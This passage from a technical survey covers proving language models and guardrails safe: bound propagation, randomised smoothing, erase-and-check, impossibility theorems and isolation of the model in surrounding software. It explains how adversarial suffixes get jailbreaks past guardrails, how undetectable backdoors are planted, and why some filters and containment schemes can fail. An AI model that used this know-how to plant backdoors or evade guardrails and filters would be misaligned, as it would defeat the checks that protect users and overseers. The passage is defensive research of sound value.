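An attacker who can add 20 tokens to the end of a request, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can choose from $10^{100}$ endings. BEAVER would need a separate calculation for each one, which is more than any computer could do. A proof that covers every ending has to treat them as a set and work out what the network could do with any of them.

Computer scientists already do this for smaller networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN, one of the leading tools, searches for a proof that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a region. Hsieh's *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs* reports that it won the international competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2024. Hsieh's project applies these proofs to control systems, but its work on language models is mainly attacks, defences and benchmarks.

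### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to handle a set of inputs, called interval bound propagation, is to replace every number in the network with a range. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and its first layer computes $y = 2x_1 - x_2$. The smallest possible $y$ is $2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and the largest is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.1$, so two short calculations bound $y$ for infinitely many inputs. A program can carry such ranges through every layer, and if the whole range at the end is acceptable, the property holds for every input in the set.

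The bounds become too loose when the next layer uses $x_1$ again. Suppose it computes $y - 2x_1$, which equals $-x_2$ and so always lies between −0.3 and −0.1. The program has kept only the ranges, not the fact that $y$ depends on $x_1$. It combines the lowest $y$ with the highest $x_1$, and the highest $y$ with the lowest $x_1$, and gets a range of −0.7 to 0.3. This result is sound, because it contains the true range, but it is five times as wide and doesn't prove that the output is negative.

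Each further layer can make this worse. For example, a network might start with two numbers $a$ and $b$, both between −1 and 1, and replace them with $a+b$ and $a-b$ at every layer. Two layers together turn $a$ into $2a$ and $b$ into $2b$, so the true ranges double every two layers. The computed ranges double at every layer, so after 12 layers they are 64 times as wide as the true ones.

A better method, linear bound propagation, tracks how each number in the network depends on the input. It keeps two linear formulas for each number, a lower bound and an upper bound. This gives the exact answer in both examples above, because $y - 2x_1$ simplifies to $-x_2$. The method loses accuracy only where the network performs a non-linear operation, such as multiplying two numbers that both depend on the input.

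Unfortunately, transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, constantly multiply varying quantities together. In a step called attention, the network compares pairs of tokens by multiplying numbers derived from one token (the query) by numbers derived from the other (the key). It turns the resulting scores into weights and uses them to average information from the tokens. If an attacker can change the tokens, both factors in these multiplications vary.

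Suppose $q$ and $k$ each lie between 0 and 1. Then $q$ and $k$ are both linear upper bounds on their product, but each is loose in places. When $q$ is 1 and $k$ is 0, the product is 0, but the bound $q$ allows anything up to 1. The smaller of the two bounds is always at least as tight, but it isn't linear, and a program that tracked both possibilities would double its number of cases at every multiplication.

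*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two bounds instead, for example 30% of one and 70% of the other. Any such mixture is a valid bound, so the program can adjust the proportions for each multiplication until the final bound is tight enough or time runs out.

They tested this on ten small classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. In each test, the program looked for the largest distance within which one word's embedding vector could move while the label provably stayed the same. With one layer, the method did about as well as an earlier one that uses a single bound. With six layers, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large, presumably because the earlier method's errors built up over more layers.

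The six-layer classifier, which is 512 numbers wide, seems to be near the limit of what anyone has verified end to end in this way. It has roughly ten million parameters, not counting its word vectors. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models on which Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER, is about 7,000 times larger. Liu and colleagues also simplified one of the classifier's standard operations, and it only has to choose between two labels rather than write text as a language model does.

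A certified distance is also hard to interpret in terms of actual words. The certificate covers replacing "good" with "great" only if the vector for "great" lies within that distance of the vector for "good", and most vectors in the region don't belong to any word.

### How loose the bounds are

When a program fails to certify a network, it is usually hard to tell whether the network is fragile or the bounds are loose. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, investigated this for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, units that each carry out their own attention step. Ataei bounded each head separately, using a method that treats the head's operations together. Linear bound propagation gave looser bounds on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

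Linear bound propagation gives loose bounds because it takes one operation at a time and adds up the worst cases. Often no single change to the input can push every operation to its maximum, so the total overstates the true worst case. Ataei's method avoids much of this looseness. For small changes, halving the size of the change cuts the method's maximum error to about a quarter.

A program can also efficiently find the exact worst case for one attention head if the attacker can only swap tokens for others on a list. But if the query and the keys can vary freely within ranges, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so probably no program can solve every case efficiently. We also can't tell from a bound on one head what happens when its output passes through the rest of the network.

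Alpha-beta-CROWN can also tighten its bounds by cutting a problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one. This works well when a few cuts are enough. But halving the range of every number in one 512-number word vector would produce about $10^{154}$ pieces, so a program has to be very selective about which ranges to cut.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomised smoothing, uses only the network's outputs. Software runs the network on many altered copies of an input and averages the results. This suits a guardrail that decides whether a prompt is harmful. The software hides some of the prompt's tokens at random in each copy, and blocks the prompt if the guardrail flags, say, more than half of the copies.

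An attacker who changes $d$ tokens affects only the copies in which at least one of them is visible. If the software hides each token with probability $\beta$, then all $d$ are hidden in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, and those copies look the same as if there had been no attack. So if the guardrail flags a share $p$ of the copies of the original harmful request, the share it flags after the attack is at least

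$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

Suppose $p$ is 99% and the software hides 90% of the tokens. After the attacker changes six tokens, the guardrail still flags at least 52% of the copies, so the software blocks the prompt whatever the six new tokens are. After seven changes, the formula guarantees only 47%, which isn't enough. If the software hides only half the tokens, a single change lowers the guaranteed share to 49%. The guardrail therefore needs to recognise a harmful request from a small fraction of its words, preferably without flagging similar fragments of harmless requests.

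The formula works with any guardrail, including a closed commercial model, because it uses only the guardrail's verdicts. The share $p$ has to be estimated from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds at a stated confidence level.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies this approach to harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. With GPT-4o as the guardrail, and random tokens in place of hidden ones, the average certificate covered 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only a block of tokens at the end, certificates for Llama-3-8B covered 6.41 tokens on average. The researchers prove that no method can guarantee more when $p$ is the only thing known about the guardrail. Guaranteeing more changed tokens would therefore require a guardrail with a higher $p$ or some knowledge of how the guardrail works.

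The researchers also attacked several defences with endings of up to 20 tokens. Nearly all the defences without randomness failed on every prompt, while the randomised ones withstood the attack on more than 60% of prompts. The researchers think randomness makes it harder for the attacking program to find a successful ending, even where one exists, so the second result may overstate how safe these defences are. An ending of 20 tokens can also make a harmful request harmless, for example by telling the model to refuse and explain the danger. A guardrail would be right to let such a prompt through, so a certificate for long endings would sometimes guarantee the wrong verdict.

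### Certificates that depend on the attack

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in the prompt, gets the model's reply to each copy, and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of not jailbreaking the model, then with $N$ copies the defence works with probability

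$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For ten copies and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, that is 99.4%. But $\alpha$ is hard to determine. SmoothLLM's proof calculates it by assuming that an attack always fails once some number $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that this is rarely true, because the success rates of real attacks fall gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability once $k$ characters have changed.

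This is more realistic, but the probability comes from measurements of known attacks. The guarantee wouldn't apply to a new attack that survived the changes better. The masking formula, by contrast, holds for any replacement tokens, however the attacker found them.

Several newer papers extend smoothing. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens instead of hiding them, and adapts the deletion rate to the input. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and a defence that needs no access to the model's internals.

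Published certificates can also be wrong. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a guarantee that holds for an average of 14.6 changed tokens, for a version of Llama-3-8B that is given 70% of the tokens in each copy of the prompt. But a single changed token then appears in 70% of the copies, enough to outvote the rest, so a proof that treats the model as a black box can't guarantee safety against even one. The error is that the theorem states a weaker condition than its proof derives. The paper also reports that the measured success rate of one attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the theorem, but it is evidence only about that attack.

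### Erase-and-check

If the attacker can only add text, there is a much simpler proof. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a procedure called erase-and-check:

1. Run a guardrail on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the guardrail again. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the guardrail flagged any of these versions.

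Suppose the guardrail flags "Send me Dana's private address", and an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish that would normally get the request through. After 20 erasures, the guardrail runs on the original request and flags it. With $d$ set to 20, the check takes at most 21 runs of the guardrail and covers all $10^{100}$ endings.

The share of attacked requests that erase-and-check blocks is therefore at least the share of ordinary harmful requests that the guardrail flags. Kumar and colleagues could measure this without running a single attack. With Llama 2 as the guardrail, the certified rate was 92% on 520 requests from AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests kept out of the training data. (By the formula for a test with no failures, 120 requests without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.5% on similar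 requests.)

Smoothing relies on a majority of copies, so an attacker can try to get most of them past the guardrail. Erase-and-check treats a prompt as harmful if even one version is flagged. It can use this rule because it protects only against attackers making a harmful prompt look harmless, and hardly anyone would want to do the reverse.

The drawback is more false alarms, because a harmless prompt can have a harmful beginning. "Send me Dana's address if I'm on the approved list" becomes "Send me Dana's address" when its ending is erased. In the researchers' tests, at least 97% of harmless prompts still got through with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT had written those prompts, and the DistilBERT training data included shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe. Real customers' emails might cause more false alarms.

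The time needed for checking depends on where the attacker can add text. If the attacker can add one block anywhere in the prompt, the guardrail has to check every version of the prompt with one block erased. A 50-token prompt has about 800 such versions for blocks of up to 20 tokens. DistilBERT handled blocks of up to 30 tokens in an average of 0.3 seconds per test prompt. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, checking soon becomes impractically slow, because a 50-token prompt has over 18 million versions with up to six tokens erased. The average time was 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

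Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants that give no guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds.

The later work on smoothing also covers changed tokens. Erase-and-check does not, because erasing tokens can't restore a word of the original request that the attacker has replaced. But the smoothing certificates cover only a few tokens, while erase-and-check can handle an added ending of any stated length. Neither method helps if the attacker translates the request or turns it into a story, because the result has too little in common with the original. These are common ways of jailbreaking a model, so a guarantee against added gibberish leaves out much of what attackers do.

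### Regions inside a guardrail

A proof would be more useful if it covered every text with a harmful meaning, however the attacker words it. Nobody has defined that set in terms of tokens. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to define it using the guardrail's internal representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They also wanted to avoid carrying bounds through a whole transformer, because the bounds would become too loose to be useful.

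Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrails to recognise toxic text, based on BERT (an older language model often used for classification), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each guardrail turns a text into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the text if the score is above a threshold. They verified only the calculation that turns the list of numbers into the score.

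They collected the lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them. The lowest score in a box is at the corner where each number with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each number with a negative weight is at the top. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the guardrail flags every point in the box. This proof is exact and takes almost no time.

Every guardrail failed, both with one box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of texts. Kezins and colleagues describe this as proof of safety holes, but the single box was bound to fail because some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored far below the thresholds, as low as 0.002 for GPT-2, and a box that contains a missed text can't pass. Running the guardrail on the texts would also have shown that it had holes, and would have identified the texts it missed.

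The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated how much of the probability lies above the threshold, which they call coverage. The table compares coverage with the results of an ordinary test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The last two columns are counts of these real texts, which the researchers also used to choose the threshold.

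| Guardrail | Coverage | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

Llama-3.1-8B was clearly the best guardrail in the ordinary test, but GPT-2 had the highest coverage. BERT and GPT-2 flagged almost the same number of toxic texts, yet their coverage differed by 35 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the clouds don't match the real distribution of toxic texts very well. Coverage is calculated exactly for the clouds, but it applies to actual texts only as far as the clouds resemble those texts.

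Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raises BERT's coverage to 100%, but at least one of the 10,000 toxic texts still scores below the threshold, at 0.07. BERT also flags 59 of the 100 harmless texts at this threshold.

The regions match sets of texts only loosely. A point inside a region may not represent any text, and the researchers can't turn a failing point back into a prompt. Toxic texts can also fall outside the region. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had not used to draw it. An attacker's prompt might well fall outside the box too, and the proof would not apply to it.

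Closing this gap would require proving that every text in a stated set has a representation inside a verified region. The proof would have to carry bounds through the whole transformer, which Kezins and colleagues did not do because the bounds get too loose.

### Proofs built from an explanation of the network

Bounds get loose partly because the verifier uses no information about the algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm, and a proof could use the result. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on a toy task called Max-of-K, in which a small transformer receives K numbers and has to output the largest.

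Suppose the network takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a program can run the network on all of them and calculate its exact accuracy. With 20 numbers, there are about $10^{36}$ inputs, which is far too many to run.

Suppose a researcher has found that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified version of the proof, a program checks how much more attention the larger number gets in each pair of numbers, and whether the network copies each number correctly. There are only 2,016 pairs, however many numbers the network receives. If the difference in attention is always large enough and the network copies every number correctly, its output is right for every input.

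Short proofs usually give weaker results. Running the network on all 17 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, whereas a proof based on an explanation gives only a minimum, because it has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The researchers found that a better understanding of the network allowed shorter proofs, and that tighter bounds indicated more faithful explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high minimum with little computation.

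The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. A trained network contains many small irregularities that look like noise and have no known explanation. They probably mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the worst direction, and the effect grows as one part of the network feeds into the next. Interval arithmetic has much the same problem. The researchers suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which might be more practical but would not guarantee anything about the worst case.

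Their networks had a single layer made up only of attention. Language models have many layers, and between the attention steps they have components that the proofs did not cover. *Evaluating Explanations* lists follow-up work from 2024 and 2025, but nobody seems to have produced a proof of this kind for a language model that people use.

### What the email assistant could get

If the company put an erase-and-check guardrail in front of its assistant, it could guarantee that a request for Dana's address that the guardrail recognises would stay blocked with any 20 tokens added to the end. With smoothing, it might be able to guarantee the same when two or three words are changed. But the guarantee covers a differently worded request, such as one asking how to reach Dana at home, only if the guardrail recognises that request too.

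These guarantees cover the guardrail's verdict on a prompt, not the assistant's reply. In principle, smoothing could also cover replies. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a version in which an oracle checks the model's reply to each altered prompt, and the formula then limits how much an attacker can raise the share of bad replies. The researchers certified only guardrails, and they expect that useful certificates for replies may remain difficult to get.

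## Theorems about what cannot be verified

Better methods may overcome today's loose bounds and slow programs, but some theorems show that no method of a certain kind can ever work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses several such theorems to argue that nobody can verify alignment in general, though it accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. How much a developer should worry depends on what each theorem assumes.

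### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for every program and input. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

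A perfect leak checker that worked on every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then emails Dana's address to a stranger. The new program leaks the address if and only if T stops, so checking it for leaks would determine whether T stops. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version, which works for any property of this kind.

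The theorem doesn't apply to properties of how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check. It rules out only a checker that gives the right answer every time, so a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used the same proof with harm to humans in place of the leak. They assumed that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and concluded that no control strategy could block such a machine in every case where it would do harm and in no others. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but they think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change couldn't be restricted in this way.

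The paper attracted a lot of press attention when a journal published it in 2021. A reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), points out that similar reasoning would seem to make all programs unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a developer wants to know about a particular one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

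This reply is right about most software, but not about every particular program. No procedure can decide, for every input, whether a program that runs any code it receives will do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption is meant to cover this case. CSER's better answer is that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary code. If the email assistant has to run customers' code, for example, the company can stop every program after a minute, and it is easy to find out whether a program finishes within that time.

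The definition of containment is also very demanding, because a control strategy has to block the machine whenever it would do harm and allow everything else. A strategy that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless would not meet this definition, but a company might still be satisfied with it if it let enough useful work through.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, and recommend building systems out of operations that already have proofs. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. This approach avoids Rice's theorem, but somebody would still have to find operations that are powerful enough to be useful and simple enough to prove things about.

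### A fixed model is decidable in principle

A deployed language model is much more limited than an arbitrary program. Its weights are fixed, it accepts a limited number of tokens, the software limits the length of its replies, and the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A program could therefore run the model on every possible prompt, work through every possible reply, and determine whether any of them contains a listed address. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but there are far too many prompts to try in practice.

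Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, worked out how much these limits matter for transformer encoders, which read a text and classify it, as BERT does. They asked whether there is any text at all that a given encoder accepts. The answer depends on what they assume about the encoder:

- With texts of any length and idealised arithmetic, the problem is undecidable for some kinds of encoder.
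- With a limit on the length of the text, it is decidable.
- With a fixed number of bits per number, it is decidable even for texts of any length. But for a broad class of such encoders, the time needed for the hardest cases provably grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

The assumptions that make the problem decidable hold for real guardrails. However, Sälzer and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic method that is never wrong and always gives an answer would be impractical for fixed-precision encoders in general.

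### NP-completeness

Verification already takes a lot of computation for much simpler networks. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether any input in one stated region leads to an output in another, such as whether any nearby position of another aircraft produces the advice "clear of conflict". They claimed that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

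In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found mistakes in the proof and repaired them. To show that solutions are easy to check, they suppose it is known which ReLUs are on and which are off. The network is then linear, so linear programming can quickly find a suitable input or show that there isn't one.

The proof that solutions are hard to find uses a network that encodes a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and the output reaches a target value only if the statements satisfy every condition in the puzzle. Anyone who could quickly find an input that reaches the target could also quickly solve the puzzle, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. In the original proof, a small part of the network was meant to restrict each input to 0 or 1, but it also allowed every value in between. A corrected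 proof shows that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

We can conclude little about any particular network from a worst-case result. A network with 300 ReLUs has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of on and off, too many for any computer to try one at a time. But Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype networks of this size for avoiding aircraft collisions, including that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search, so it had far fewer combinations to try.

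An annual competition gives some idea of what researchers now attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that alpha-beta-CROWN won again. Programs earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, which discouraged guessing. The tasks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where an attacker could change anything from a single pixel to the whole image. The transformers, though, had only two or three layers and classified small images with about 60% accuracy. Their designers had cut them down because transformers are hard to verify. The networks for classifying sentences had about 4,000 parameters.

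The designers also trained one of the transformers partly on its interval bounds. Such training can make a network easier to verify. This doesn't contradict the NP-completeness theorem, which only concerns methods that must be fast on every network.

### Behaviours that become rare but don't disappear

Developers usually train a model to misbehave less often, but this rarely brings the probability of misbehaviour down to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, such training can't protect a model against attackers if that probability stays above zero, however small it becomes.

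They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anybody writes a prompt. A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the text comes from the bad source are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)},$$

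so text that is typical of the bad source and untypical of the good one makes the bad source more likely to write what comes next.

Suppose one part of the email assistant, with a weight of one in ten billion, behaves like a careless clerk who gives anyone's address to anyone. An attacker writes in the clerk's style, and the clerk is about 150 times as likely as the well-behaved part to produce each sentence. After five sentences, the odds are about seven to one that the clerk writes the next one.

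The theorem gives a prompt length that is always enough. Score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and let $\gamma$ be a negative number that the bad source's average score never exceeds. Some prompt then pushes the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right),$$

where $\beta$ measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, six sentences are enough in the example. If more training made the clerk another ten billion times rarer, ten sentences would be enough.

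Other common precautions also lengthen the attack without preventing it. If the developer puts standing instructions before the prompt, the attack length needed grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the software generates $n$ replies and keeps the best, the attacker needs only about $\ln n / \beta$ more sentences.

The theorem requires a bad source that keeps behaving badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good source however long the text gets. A positive probability of bad behaviour isn't enough. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and leaks an address in one reply in a million, no prompt can make the leak more likely. The summary "anything a model might do, some prompt can make it do", which the paper's abstract comes close to, leaves out these conditions.

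It is unclear whether real models contain such a source. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama 2's internal representations of good and bad text form separate clusters, which fits their theory. They couldn't extract the bad source itself, so they trained another copy of the model to behave badly and used its text as prompts. About three sentences were enough to make the original model behave badly, roughly as the theory predicted. But a model that wasn't a mixture might respond in the same way, so the result doesn't establish that the original model contains a bad source. They left direct investigation of the mixture assumption to future work.

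Nobody seems to have tested directly since then whether models are mixtures of the kind the theorem requires. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes later work on "elasticity", the tendency of aligned models to revert towards what they learned before alignment, and on "shallow safety alignment", in which safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Both suggest that training often leaves the unwanted behaviour in place, but neither shows that models are such mixtures.

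Even if they are, the theorem covers only the model's own output. A filter that blocks every listed address reduces the probability of sending one to zero, so a prompt cannot amplify it. A limit on prompt length may also help if the shortest successful attack is longer than the limit.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The discussion so far has assumed an honest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could hide a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by slightly changing a few details. The classifier would otherwise behave normally.

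The researchers proved that this is possible for any classifier if the bank can only run it and look at the answers. Even if the bank had a clean copy for comparison, it could not find a single application on which the two disagree with any feasible amount of computation. The proof assumes, as much of computer security does, that secure digital signatures exist, because anyone who could find such an application could also forge a signature.

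For two simpler training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the network's weights and training data. This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. It doesn't cover the methods developers use to train language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open which other training methods have the same weakness.

This stronger result is a serious problem for verification. Suppose a training method produces only robust classifiers, whose answers don't change when an input changes slightly, and a dishonest firm can plant undetectable backdoors in them. A sound verifier must never certify a classifier with a backdoor. If the verifier is also efficient, it can hardly ever certify one without a backdoor either, because otherwise anyone could use its verdicts to detect backdoors. The firm's customers would need further evidence, such as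 a proof of how the firm trained the classifier.

Cryptographers have methods for proving that a computation followed agreed steps, though they require considerably more work from the firm. The firm would also have to show that it chose its random numbers fairly, since it could hide a backdoor in them. These proofs only help a bank that knows which training method it wants. If the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise, it may have no agreed method to check against.

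The bank can disable a backdoor without detecting it by adding random noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing. But the bank has to know roughly how large the hidden changes are, and a firm that knows about the noise can design the backdoor to survive it.

Statistical bounds on ordinary use still hold despite the theorem. Inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or testing would reveal them. If a supplier's email assistant had such a backdoor, 3,000 clean replies to randomly chosen customers would still put an upper bound on its leak rate for those customers, but would give no protection against somebody who has the key. The theorem is also not evidence that backdoors like this arise by accident.

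### Filters that do less computation than the model

A company that doesn't trust a model might filter the prompts sent to it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter can work if it must run much faster than the model and can't fully inspect the model's weights, even if it learns from the model's answers during training. To count as working, a filter must let innocent prompts through.

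The proof assumes that some problems take a minimum amount of time to solve, however much computing power is used in parallel. A model with more time can extract information from a prompt that a faster filter can't, so the filter can't distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Ball and colleagues think it is realistic for the filter to be weaker than the model. They argue that if it were as capable, the company could use it instead of the model, and would have to worry about whether the filter was safe too. They also prove that when a model cooperates with an attacker, even a filter that runs longer than the model can fail.

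They also prove a theorem about filters on replies, and this one covers filters that do more computation than the model. But it concerns replies whose harmfulness is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. The researchers point out that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't affect a string match against the private list, but it could apply to a filter meant to catch every harmful piece of advice.

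The researchers acknowledge that the models in these proofs are artificial, but say that attackers have exploited artificial-looking weaknesses before, including one in the cryptocurrency Ethereum that led to the theft of over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it isn't evidence that today's models defeat their filters in this way.

The conclusion that no filter outside the model can make it safe is stronger than the theorems support. They show that some models defeat such filters, but a particular company's model may not be one of them. Nor do they contradict guardrail certificates, which guarantee only that a request the filter already recognises will stay blocked after certain changes. The theorems also cover only filters that can't look inside the model, as the first check in Anthropic's latest guardrail does.

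### Which strategies remain

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | A checker that is right about every program | Checkers that can answer "don't know"; systems built from parts with proofs |
| NP-completeness | Probably, a method that is fast on every ReLU network | Proofs for particular networks, especially those trained to be verifiable |
| Wolf and colleagues | Making a behaviour rare as a guarantee against attackers, if the model is the right kind of mixture | Blocking the behaviour completely; failure rates for a stated prompt distribution |
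| Goldwasser and colleagues | Black-box tests as proof that an untrusted supplier's classifier has no backdoor | Failure rates in ordinary use; proofs of how the supplier trained it |
| Ball and colleagues | A fast external prompt filter as a full guarantee for every model | Filters for properties that are easy to judge; filters that use the model's internals |

A developer who wants a guarantee despite these theorems can choose a narrow property and build the system so that proving it is practical. Alfonseca and colleagues would object that a system restricted enough to verify couldn't help with the hardest problems. They may be right, but that is a prediction about engineering that none of these theorems proves.

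## Guarantees from the software around the model

One way to make a proof practical is to prove something about the software around the model rather than the model itself. The email assistant's model only produces text, and an ordinary program decides whether that text becomes an outgoing message. The company can prove what this program will do with whatever the model writes. The proof holds for any model, regardless of its size or training.

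### The HACMS programme

Engineers have already protected aircraft in a similar way. In 2012 the American defence research agency DARPA began a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). It covered a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, a red team could take over the aircraft remotely, according to DARPA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how the team got in through a flaw in the quadcopter's video camera software, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its link to the ground, and flew it to the team's own base.

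Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods (DARPA, 2025). The new design used seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that it keeps programs apart, so an attacker who took over one program couldn't use it to interfere with another. A new autopilot accepted only authenticated commands that followed the communication protocol.

The red team later had six weeks with Little Bird, and more access to its network than real attackers could expect, but couldn't break its defences, according to WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code*. At the end of the programme they attacked it in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed again.

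*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the autopilot's guarantee covered only malformed messages. A harmful command in the right format, from somebody with valid credentials, would still have got through. Darren Cofer, who worked on the project at Rockwell Collins, overstated the result when he said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017).

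In a follow-on project, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on the seL4 kernel. The test was done in simulation. The kernel isolated the software and controlled all its inputs and outputs, so nobody had to prove anything about the software itself. A company could isolate a language model in the same way.

### How CaMeL handles an email

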